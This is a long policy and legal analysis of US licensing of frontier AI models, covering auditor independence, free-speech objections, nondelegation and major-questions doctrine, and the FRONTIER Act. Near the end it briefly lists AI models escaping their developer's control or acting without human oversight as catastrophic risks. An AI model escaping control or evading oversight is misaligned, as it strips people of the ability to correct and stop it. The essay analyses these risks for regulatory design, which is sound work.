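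Honest reports may also have less effect on AI companies than on factories in Gujarat. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so the worst polluters had good reason to fear an accurate reading. Under the July FRONTIER text, a developer that took poor precautions but posed no imminent danger could keep selling its model after an accurate report. Congress would need to add a penalty for leaving serious problems unfixed, with a public official deciding when to impose it.

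Random assignment would be harder with about five developers than with hundreds of factories. An IVO might get no clients one year and have to dismiss its staff, so it might need longer assignments or a guaranteed income from the common pool. IVOs would also need protection from liability if something went wrong. The FRONTIER Act gives them very broad protection, allowing lawsuits over a catastrophe only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. That may persuade more firms to enter the market, but an IVO could then be careless without having to compensate the victims.

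The Gujarat auditors faced pressure from the plants, and the experiment did not test what happens when a government wants a particular result. An Under Secretary who assigned the IVOs could send the most lenient one to a friend's company. A public lottery among qualified IVOs would prevent that, unless the Under Secretary had already refused to license the strict ones.

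## The case against any release licence, and the free speech argument

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to admit auditors but would still let them release models without anyone's permission. Opponents of release licences want developers to keep that freedom. They object to any requirement to ask for permission, so protecting the regulator's head from dismissal or requiring a judge's order would not satisfy them.

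### The policy case

A licence costs large and small developers roughly the same. If the tests, lawyers and paperwork for one model came to $20 million, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 40% for one with $50 million. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, warned in 2023 that some AI executives wanted regulation because it would shield them from start-ups. The firm's *AI and the First Amendment*, a discussion of disclosure laws, also calls for rules that let small developers compete on equal terms. Some large companies oppose licensing too. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, urged Congress in 2023 to hold AI developers accountable for harm instead of creating a licensing regime.

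The cost objection is weaker if the licence covers only frontier models, since anyone who can afford to train one can probably afford the tests. It is stronger for developers who publish their weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. If a licence required safeguards that users couldn't remove, these developers might never get one, and the closed models would lose their cheapest competitors.

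Opponents also worry about delay. In spring 2026 Anthropic wanted to let more organisations use its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The White House refused, and Anthropic complied, according to Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. He quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, as saying that pre-approval would slow deployment, raise barriers to entry and concentrate power in regulators' hands. Barkley wanted Congress to pass a national framework instead. Mowshowitz accepts that these drawbacks are real but would still support a formal licence limited to the biggest models. He notes that CAISI's voluntary tests have not noticeably slowed releases.

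The most serious objection is that officials could use licences to control what people say and read. Television stations already need a federal licence. In September 2025 the head of the Federal Communications Commission, Brendan Carr, threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC suspended his show within hours. The show returned six days later. The commission had not revoked a licence or begun a case.

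An AI regulator could apply the same pressure to a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use for information. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, asks conservatives and liberals to imagine their opponents deciding what AI may say. He cites Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which directs agencies to use politically neutral models. Barthold thinks the order may be lawful because the government is choosing its own tools, but that it would not be if a President applied the same rule to everyone's.

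#### Liability instead of a licence

*Freedom First*, from the Advocates, another libertarian group, opposes any licensing requirement for AI development and would rely on existing laws against fraud, defamation and discrimination. Harmless models would then reach the public immediately, and courts would deal with injuries after they happened, so nobody would have to predict them.

Liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. A developer worth $5 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can cover at most 1% of it. Congress could require insurance, but an insurer that refused to cover a model would then keep it off the market, much as a licensing agency would by refusing a licence.

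Liability can also restrict speech. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, describes the case of two people who needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold the guide's publisher liable because it feared that such lawsuits would discourage authors from sharing useful information. FIRE cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers and worries that chatbots will stop answering practical questions.

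Anyone who prefers liability to a licence on free speech grounds must therefore explain why those grounds do not also rule out liability. The best answer is probably that a lawsuit can be limited to what an AI agent did, such as breaking into a bank. FIRE accepts that an agent acting in the world may not have the same protection as a chatbot giving information.

### Prior restraint

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press. One of its main purposes was to prevent a system like England's, which required printers to get a licence until 1695. Under a prior restraint, the government bans speech before publication or requires the speaker to get permission first. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, even when the government could lawfully punish the speaker afterwards.

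In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart said the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a district judge found that the government had met this standard and barred a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

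FIRE applied this doctrine to the export directive against Anthropic. In a statement carried by The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic! Satanologist stress-tests the First Amendment!* (2026), it said that the controls served as "a prior restraint or a licensing system" for expressive systems. This argument differs from the retaliation claim Anthropic won in California, which depended on official motive. A licensing law can be an unlawful prior restraint even if the official who runs it is fair.

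But the doctrine applies only if the licence restricts speech, and that depends on what the developer cannot do without one.

### What a licence might restrict

#### Source code

The leading case on whether code is speech began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. According to Lawfare, the State Department refused to let him share either the source code (the text that programmers write) or a paper about it, and a district court ruled that both were speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the export licensing rules were a prior restraint on scientific expression.

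The ruling is famous but has limited force, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed the rules, and the rehearing never took place. Even the original opinion did not cover all software.

Later courts protected code but gave governments more room to regulate what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the code was speech but found that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock the discs rather than the ideas a programmer might learn by reading it.

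Most release licences would not restrict source code. A developer could publish its training code without a licence but would need permission to offer the finished model. *Bernstein* would matter much more if Congress required a licence to publish AI research.

#### Weights

No court appears to have decided whether a model's weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but advises Congress to build free speech safeguards into any licence for weights.

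Weights are harder to defend as expression than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the author thinks. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, compares weights to instructions for a machine, but treats the training algorithms that engineers discuss with one another as probably protected. Developers can reply that researchers study weights and learn from them. They can also cite *Corley*, where the court said that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be a novel, but that is because a reader could turn it back into English, which no one can do with weights.

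A licence to publish weights would mainly affect open-weight developers. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret, so for them the free speech argument is about what the models produce.

#### Outputs

Developers' best argument rests on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had limited the power of large social media companies to remove or demote users' posts. A majority of the Supreme Court explained that a company arranging a feed according to its own standards is making editorial choices, as a newspaper does. Barthold argues that AI developers do the same when they choose training data, decide how a model should behave and set its guardrails.

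This part of *Moody* was guidance, as Barthold acknowledges. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly considered everything the laws covered. It also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Developers choose a chatbot's general character, but nobody at the company chooses each answer.

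Lower courts are still working out how broadly *Moody* applies. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose treated a platform's decision to block speech as protected but its recommendations as unprotected, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly disagrees with the ruling. A chatbot's answer resembles a recommendation more than a decision to remove a post.

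The best-known ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after talking to one. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The case then settled (Lyons, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, 2026), so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts her ruling with one from a Georgia state court suggesting that such output could be expressive.

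The question is now before another federal court. OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment in a lawsuit brought by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband (Capriel (2026), in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Scholars disagree about whose speech, if anyone's, a chatbot's answer is. Davis+Gilbert and other lawyers have only trial court rulings to report so far. Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. He disagrees with Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, who often see outputs as the speech of the model's creators, and with Cass Sunstein, who emphasises users. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) points out that restrictions on AI can raise free speech problems by affecting human readers, even though AI is not human.

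The strongest argument for protecting a chatbot's ordinary answers rests on readers' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld an American's right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without first asking the post office to deliver it. This argument applies even if nobody at the AI company meant what the chatbot said. It is much weaker for an agent that sends commands to a stranger's computer, because nobody receives those commands as information.

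#### Users' access

A licence could also let a model operate but limit who may use it. The leading case is *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. The law kept them from much ordinary news and debate, including on sites that had nothing to do with their crimes.

A narrower limit on release may survive a First Amendment challenge. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law banning the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it, although about 170 million Americans used it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but accepted Congress's concern that China could collect users' data. The government would rely heavily on this case to defend a licence that kept an AI model from the public because of a foreign security threat.

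Courts have also become more willing to accept age checks. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that precedent now rules out one challenge to a Texas age-verification requirement. FIRE's Nico Perrino wrote in The Eternally Radical Idea's *Nico Perrino on the most important free speech fight* that such rulings threaten decades of free speech law.

Some judges may not consider the free speech argument at all. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to suspend the account of a man accused of stalking and making death threats, without hearing from him. OpenAI cited *Packingham*, but the court did not address the argument, according to The Gold Report's *Big Tech Takes a Surprising Stand for Free Speech*. A temporary order against one apparently dangerous person is weak evidence of how courts would treat a law that keeps a model from everyone.

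### Content-based and content-neutral rules

If a licence does restrict speech, the next issue is the reason for the restriction. If a city bans loudspeakers after 10 pm, the rule is content-neutral because it applies whatever the speaker says. A ban on loudspeaker messages about abortion is content-based. If the city banned only messages opposing abortion, the rule would also be viewpoint-based, which courts treat most harshly.

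Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral rule. The government must show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict substantially more speech than necessary, but it does not have to choose the least restrictive measure.

A content-based rule normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this test, as the think tank LawAI explains in a commentary on compelled disclosure. If a less restrictive measure would work as well, the government usually loses. Michel Paradis argued in Lawfare in 2024 that, after *Moody*, rules aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny. His argument goes too far if it covers rules about what a model can do to other computers. EFF, which defends users' right to chatbot output, accepts that governments may regulate chatbots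 if they tailor the rules to the harm.

### Open-ended permits and film censors

Even a neutral-sounding permit requirement can be unlawful if it lets an official refuse a permit for almost any reason. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, required newspapers to get an annual permit from the mayor for newsracks on public property. The mayor had to state a reason for refusing, but that reason could be just that the permit was not in the public interest. He could also add any conditions he thought reasonable.

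The Supreme Court struck down this power by four votes to three in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988). A newspaper that needed the mayor's approval every year might soften its coverage of him even if nobody in his office asked it to. If he refused a permit, a court would struggle to tell whether his stated reason was genuine. The Court therefore let the newspaper challenge the law without first applying for a permit and being turned down.

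The same reasoning would apply to a law that let an AI regulator refuse any model "contrary to the public interest". But the Court limited *Lakewood* to permits closely connected with expression. A building permit does not qualify just because a newspaper needs one for new offices. A developer would therefore first have to show that releasing a model is closely connected with expression.

The Court required further safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. Maryland law set no deadline for a court decision, and in one earlier case a distributor had waited six months to win on appeal. The Court unanimously overturned Freedman's conviction.

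Under *Freedman*, a censor must approve a film within a short fixed period or go to court to stop it. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film, and the court must decide promptly. Any ban before the court rules may last only long enough to preserve the existing situation.

Applied to AI, this would mean that a regulator could not keep a model off the market by failing to decide. The American AI Security Act comes closer to this standard than the MONITOR Act because it sets a 30-day review, with one possible extension, while the MONITOR Act has no deadline. But *Freedman* would also require the government to start the lawsuit, while most licensing laws leave that to the rejected applicant.

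The Court does not demand all this of every permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit rule for large gatherings in parks without requiring the city to go to court, because officials were not judging what people would say. The rule still needed standards clear enough for a court to enforce.

Mark calls an AI licence a textbook administrative prior restraint, but concludes that the First Amendment does not rule out regulation. Safety tests that ignore a model's opinions might count as content-neutral and so be exempt from the *Freedman* requirements. Because tests of written answers might not be content-neutral, Mark also considers whether a licence could pass strict scrutiny. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Mark's paper, calls it "a starting point for future work" on a subject outside its team's expertise.

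### Two licensing rules compared

#### No release without a cyberattack test

Suppose a law bars developers from releasing a frontier model until the regulator has tested whether the model can break into a set of realistic computer networks. A model that breaks into too many of them gets no licence unless its developer adds adequate safeguards.

The government would rely on *Corley* and argue that it is regulating what the model does. The examiners would not consider whether the model praised or insulted the President, and a model that broke into the networks without producing any readable text would still fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, preventing attacks on hospitals and power grids is clearly an important interest.

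A developer would have a better free speech argument if the test also counted written explanations of how to attack a network, because people can read those, and a textbook with the same explanation needs no licence. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court treated a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups as a content-based restriction on speech. It still upheld the ban by six votes to three, deferring to the government's judgment about national security. That case concerned help for known terrorist groups, whereas most of a model's users are ordinary people.

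The government's evidence has also improved since September 2025, when Mark's paper said that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. This makes the risk much harder to dismiss as speculation, though it does not prove that every model with hacking skills is dangerous.

The developer could still show that a milder measure would work, such as releasing the model only to verified users. Or it could show, as Anthropic tried to in June, that rival models already on sale can do the same things. The rule would probably survive if it tested the model's actions, had a published pass mark and a short deadline, and let the developer go to court quickly. A rule that let an official refuse any model with "concerning" cyber abilities would be much easier to strike down.

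#### No release of models that spread misinformation

If courts treat ordinary chatbot answers as speech, this rule would almost certainly fail as applied to them. The rule is content-based because an examiner would have to read the model's answers about vaccines, elections or wars and decide whether they were true. It would also be viewpoint-based if the examiner favoured the government's side of a disputed question.

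A statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, lied about having received the Medal of Honor and was convicted under a law against such lies. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Four of the six justices in the majority suggested that a public database of genuine recipients would have exposed liars without punishing speech. The government may still punish fraud and defamation, which require more than a false statement.

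The rule would also give the regulator wide discretion, because every frontier model sometimes gets facts wrong. An official could refuse any developer a licence and justify the refusal with a false answer its model had actually given. Setting a maximum error rate would not solve this, since someone would still choose the questions and decide which answers were correct.

California's new law on companion chatbots raises a similar problem. Its restrictions include one on "excessive praise or flattery" of minors, and FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* asks how a developer is supposed to know what counts as excessive. The state has a stronger interest in protecting children than in correcting adults' opinions, so the law may do better in court than a general misinformation rule.

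### Drugs and reactors

Supporters of licensing reply that nobody calls it censorship when the government licenses a drug or a nuclear reactor, both of which can injure people without communicating anything to them. They argue that a model able to break into a hospital's computers should also have to undergo a safety test, even if it can produce expressive work such as poetry.

The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), when it let New York authorities close an adult bookshop because people were using the premises for prostitution. The closure stopped the shop from selling books, but the law targeted prostitution wherever it happened, regardless of what the shop sold.

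Barthold answers that a book is a product too, and that a chatbot exists mainly to talk. He thinks the government can regulate an AI company's cybersecurity and energy use, but not what its model says. Drug law supports part of his argument. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on advertising certain drugs that pharmacists mix to order, although nobody disputed the government's power to require approval before a new drug goes on sale.

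The comparison with drugs therefore applies to a model's ability to act but not to its opinions. A frontier model has both, so refusing it a licence because it can hack also keeps its lawful answers from the public. Congress could reduce this effect by letting the developer release a version without the dangerous ability, or without the tools to act on other computers, while the regulator reviews the full model.

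## How much discretion Congress can give the regulator

A licensing law that survived the free speech objections would still need a test for refusing a licence. The simplest would be one sentence telling the Commerce Secretary to block any unsafe frontier model. Congress could let the Secretary decide what counts as unsafe, or it could define the danger itself, even specifying the number of deaths. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate to let the government set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" for advanced AI. They did not specify how much of those standards Congress should write.

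People who want the regulator to answer to the President can accept a short statutory test because they expect voters to punish its misuse, but those who fear favouritism would prefer Congress to define the danger, so that a court can tell when the Secretary has exceeded that definition.

If Congress gives the regulator a vague test, such as whether a system is "unsafe", courts can strike it down for giving away Congress's lawmaking power, refuse to read a very large power into it, or decide for themselves what "unsafe" means.

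### The nondelegation doctrine

Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may leave decisions to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court adopted that phrase in 1928 and has used the doctrine to strike down legislation only twice, both times in 1935. In one of those cases, Congress had let the President approve codes of "fair competition" for almost any industry without defining fairness.

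The Court has since allowed Congress to give agencies some very loose instructions, such as telling the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to license broadcasters in the "public interest" and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air pollution limits "requisite to protect the public health".

Four justices suggested in 2019 that they wanted a stricter test, but the Supreme Court kept the existing one in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the case about the phone and internet subsidy fund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the challengers objected to the private body's role and also argued that the companies' payments were taxes and that the law put "no objective limits on the amounts raised".

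Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, replied that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. Congress had done so by describing which services and customers qualify, and by telling the FCC to raise only enough money to support them. It did not also have to set a maximum sum. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation's Reckoning for Another Day* reports this last point in a regretful tone.

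An AI law would therefore not need a casualty figure to pass this test, but it might need more than the word "unsafe". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court said that an agency with more power needs more guidance from Congress. Congress need not tell the EPA how to define a country grain elevator, but it must give the agency substantial guidance on setting air pollution limits that affect the whole economy. A developer would say that licensing frontier models is more like setting air pollution limits.

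### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, a court leaves the statute in place but requires clear wording from Congress before an agency can make a decision of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2000, when it voted five to four to reject President Clinton's plan to restrict cigarette marketing. The Court found that Congress had never clearly given the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, and Congress passed a law granting that power in 2009.

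The Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress had told the EPA to base its limits for power stations on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually looked at what cleaner equipment each station could install, but in 2015 it decided that the best system included moving much of the country's electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power.

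Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, thought it unlikely that Congress had given the agency such a decision through a little-used section of the Clean Air Act, especially since lawmakers had repeatedly declined to pass similar schemes. Justice Kagan answered in dissent that Congress uses broad words on purpose, so that an agency can deal with large problems legislators did not foresee. Supporters of a short AI clause would make the same argument.

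#### The tariff case

The doctrine came up again in February 2026, in the Supreme Court case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The President had declared drug trafficking and trade deficits national emergencies and imposed tariffs under the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Act lets the President "regulate" imports during an emergency but does not mention tariffs, and the Court ruled six to three that it does not authorise them. The Court said, as quoted by the law firm Dorsey, that if Congress had wanted to give away this power, it would have done so "clearly and with careful constraints".

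The six justices in the majority agreed on what the statute's text meant but disagreed about whether to rely on the major questions doctrine, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that relied on it. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

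This split matters for AI because most orders to halt a model would rest on an emergency or on national security. Roberts wrote that "there is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (quoted in Reason, 2026), and he made no exception for foreign affairs either. He also suggested that courts should be sceptical when a President uses an alleged emergency to take over a power of Congress, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). But this reasoning won only three votes, so it is not binding precedent. Kavanaugh had pointed out a year earlier that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

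Justices who accept the doctrine also disagree about what it is. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four opinions in the case that accept it in different ways. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power by requiring clear words. Barrett thinks it is just part of reading a text sensibly, because a reasonable reader expects Congress "to make the big-time policy calls itself" (Current Federal Tax Developments, *Supreme Court Invalidates Executive Tariffs Under IEEPA*).

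Suppose an AI regulator limited how much computing power anyone could use to train a model, under a law that never mentioned such limits. Barrett might uphold the limit if the rest of the law made clear that Congress wanted the regulator to control training. Gorsuch would probably want the law to mention such limits explicitly.

If Congress wrote that nobody may release a frontier model without a licence, neither justice would have much trouble with that requirement. The SAFE AI Act draft is just as explicit about limiting "the rate of growth in capabilities", in a clause that Hashim and colleagues quote. A regulator that claimed the same power under the word "unsafe" would have a much harder case.

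### *Loper Bright* and the meaning of words

For 40 years, judges who found a statute ambiguous had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it. Lawyers called this *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

The case arose in the herring fishery, where Congress had let a federal agency put observers on fishing boats and the agency decided that the owners should pay for them, at up to $710 a day. The statute did not make clear who should pay in this fishery, and the lower courts accepted the agency's answer. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding who should pay, and told the lower courts to work out the best reading of the statute themselves.

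Under the Court's ruling, an agency can still make a decision when the best reading of the statute is that Congress wanted the agency to choose. Congress may, for example, have let the agency define a term, or used a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides how far the discretion extends and checks that the agency used it rationally.

If a short clause requires the Secretary to block unsafe AI models, Congress could add "as the Secretary determines by regulation" after "unsafe". A judge would then have less reason to substitute another definition of "unsafe". But the added words would give the Secretary more power without more guidance, so they would strengthen the nondelegation argument against the clause.

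### Gorsuch's argument for a stricter test

When the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, Gorsuch wrote a separate concurrence arguing that courts should now police delegation harder. No other justice joined it.

Gorsuch starts with what Congress expected in the decades after *Humphrey's Executor*, when it could give an agency wide power without giving the same power to the President, who could not freely dismiss the agency's leaders. James Landis, one of the main defenders of such agencies, had worried that delegating power without this protection might end up "merely increasing" the President's own. Gorsuch thinks Congress might never have delegated so much if it had known the protection would disappear. The dissenters in *Slaughter* largely agree with this history, since they describe independence as centrally important to Congress when it created these agencies.

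*Slaughter* removed the protection and left the powers. "The ability to judge disputes in-house remains, but now the house is white," Gorsuch wrote.

Congress could take the powers back, but a President who wants to keep them can veto the bill, so recovering a power that Congress gave away by simple majority may take two-thirds of both chambers. Gorsuch calls this a ratchet. He concludes that the Court should act instead, by enforcing the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more strictly and by sending more disputes to judges and juries. Epstein Becker Green's *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means*, a law firm's analysis, reads this as a roadmap for future lawsuits. It expects much of the limit on delegation to come from the major questions doctrine, even if the nondelegation doctrine never fully revives.

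#### The reply

Justice Gorsuch concedes that Congress gave sweeping powers to agencies whose heads the President could always dismiss. The EPA is one of them, and in *Whitman* the Court upheld, without dissent, Congress's broad instructions to the agency.

The dates of his own examples also weaken his argument. He cites the Securities and Exchange Commission's power to make rules for fair markets and the FCC's power to license broadcasters in the public interest. Congress granted both powers in laws passed in 1934, a year before *Humphrey's*, when the leading case was *Myers*, which favoured the President. Neither law expressly protected the commissioners from dismissal, though Congress may still have expected Presidents to leave them alone.

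The argument about a broken bargain is weaker still for a new AI law. If Congress passes one in 2027, it will know that the President can dismiss the regulator's head, so nobody could later argue that *Slaughter* changed the bargain.

Article I's limits on delegation do not obviously become stricter when an official loses job protection. If "unsafe" is too vague a standard for Congress to give the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire at will, it is hard to see why it would be clear enough for an independent commission. Congress may have given an agency a particular power only because the agency would be independent. If the agency then loses its independence, a court could address the problem more directly by asking whether Congress would have wanted it to keep that power anyway.

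Gorsuch's warning about the ratchet applies to a new law as much as an old one, though, and Sotomayor fears the same problem. Congress has a good reason to start with a narrow power, because a President will usually sign a bill that expands it but may veto one that reduces it. Congress could also make the licensing power expire after, say, five years. It would then end without a vote, and a President who wanted to keep it would have to persuade Congress to renew it.

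### Two refusals under three clauses

Whether a court would uphold the Secretary's refusal to license a model depends on the clause that Congress wrote. For example, the Secretary might refuse one model because tests show that it can guide people with no laboratory training through growing a deadly virus, and another, which is useless in a laboratory, because it would put two million office workers out of work.

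#### "Unsafe"

If a law told the Secretary to block unsafe models, a court would probably interpret "unsafe" narrowly rather than strike down the law. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to the word "safe" in 1980, after the Labor Department cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. The justices who joined the leading opinion said that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, and that the department had to find a significant risk before it could regulate. They chose this reading partly to avoid a nondelegation problem. Only Justice Rehnquist would have struck down the provision on the ground that Congress had left the hard choice to the department.

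A court would uphold the refusal of the virus model under almost any reading of "unsafe", but it would almost certainly overturn the refusal over jobs. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a workplace safety rule that would have required 84 million workers to get a Covid vaccine or regular tests. It reasoned that Congress had told the Labor Department to deal with dangers at work, and that people could catch Covid anywhere. A judge would likewise accept that unemployment is a serious harm but find that Congress did not clearly cover it with the word "unsafe".

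Harder cases lie between these two, such as a chatbot that makes some lonely users more depressed. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide whether "unsafe" covers that kind of harm, and judges might disagree until the Supreme Court settled the question. If Congress made it a crime to release an unsafe model but didn't require a licence first, the developer could also object that nobody could be sure beforehand what the crime was.

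#### "Benefits do not outweigh catastrophic risk"

According to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act uses a balance like this only as the benchmark for private auditors. Suppose Congress made that balance the test for a licence and left "catastrophic" undefined.

This clause gives the Secretary more guidance than "unsafe" does, and Congress has long used similar clauses. Since 1972 the EPA has decided which pesticides companies may sell by weighing each pesticide's risks against its economic, social and environmental benefits. The President can dismiss the EPA's head at will, so the pesticide law is a close precedent for an AI licence.

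Weighing benefits against risks still leaves the Secretary a great deal of discretion. If the virus model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause a pandemic that kills a million people, the expected deaths are 100 a year. If its medical research would save 500 lives a year, its benefits appear to outweigh the risk. But if the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths rise to 1,000 a year and the risk appears to outweigh the benefits. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, so the Secretary could reach either result by picking a different number.

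A judge would probably let the Secretary do the weighing, since Congress plainly meant someone to exercise judgment. The judge would decide which factors the Secretary may consider. The Secretary might argue that two million lost jobs reduce the second model's benefits. A developer would reply that Congress wrote a test for catastrophes and did not clearly give the Secretary control over the labour market. The developer would probably win, but it would have a harder case than under "unsafe", because the clause gives the Secretary some reason to consider the economy.

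#### The FRONTIER Act's definition

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives help that is not publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
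- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only if the risk is also "present or impending". If Congress used the definition for licences as well, a nondelegation challenge would have almost no chance. The developer of the virus model would not win under the major questions doctrine either, because biological weapons are on the list. The refusal over jobs would fail at once because the list does not include unemployment.

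The developer of the virus model would point to the definition's exclusion for information that anyone can find in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). The steps for growing the virus might be scattered across 30 scientific papers. A judge would have to decide whether a model gives out substantially similar information when it puts those steps in order and corrects a beginner's mistakes. The judge would not defer to the Secretary's opinion on that legal question.

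The developer might also repeat Anthropic's argument from June that rival models can do the same thing. The exclusion seems to rule out that argument because it requires a source other than an AI model. But the weapons clause covers only help that is "not publicly available", and help from a rival's public chatbot is arguably available to everyone. The definition therefore supports either reading, and a court would have to decide between them.

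The longer definition makes the Secretary's power much more secure, but it also gives the developer's lawyers more words to argue about. The public still benefits on balance when the danger is one that Congress had in mind.

### New dangers

The definition works much less well for dangers it doesn't list. Suppose AI agents that trade shares set off a crash that wipes out $3 trillion of market value. The FRONTIER Act would not count this as property damage, because its definition of property leaves out "the loss of value of equity". Or suppose criminals use a model to steal $2 million from each of 1,000 small businesses. The total is $2 billion, but the Secretary would have to show that the thefts were a single incident.

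The bill's computing threshold has a similar weakness. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary may raise that number after considering improvements in algorithms and hardware, but may not lower it, even though such improvements often let developers get the same abilities with less computing power. If a developer could build a future virus model with a third of the threshold, the regulator would have no authority over it until Congress changed the law.

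The bill would require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the government would therefore learn about many problems but could act only on large events. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

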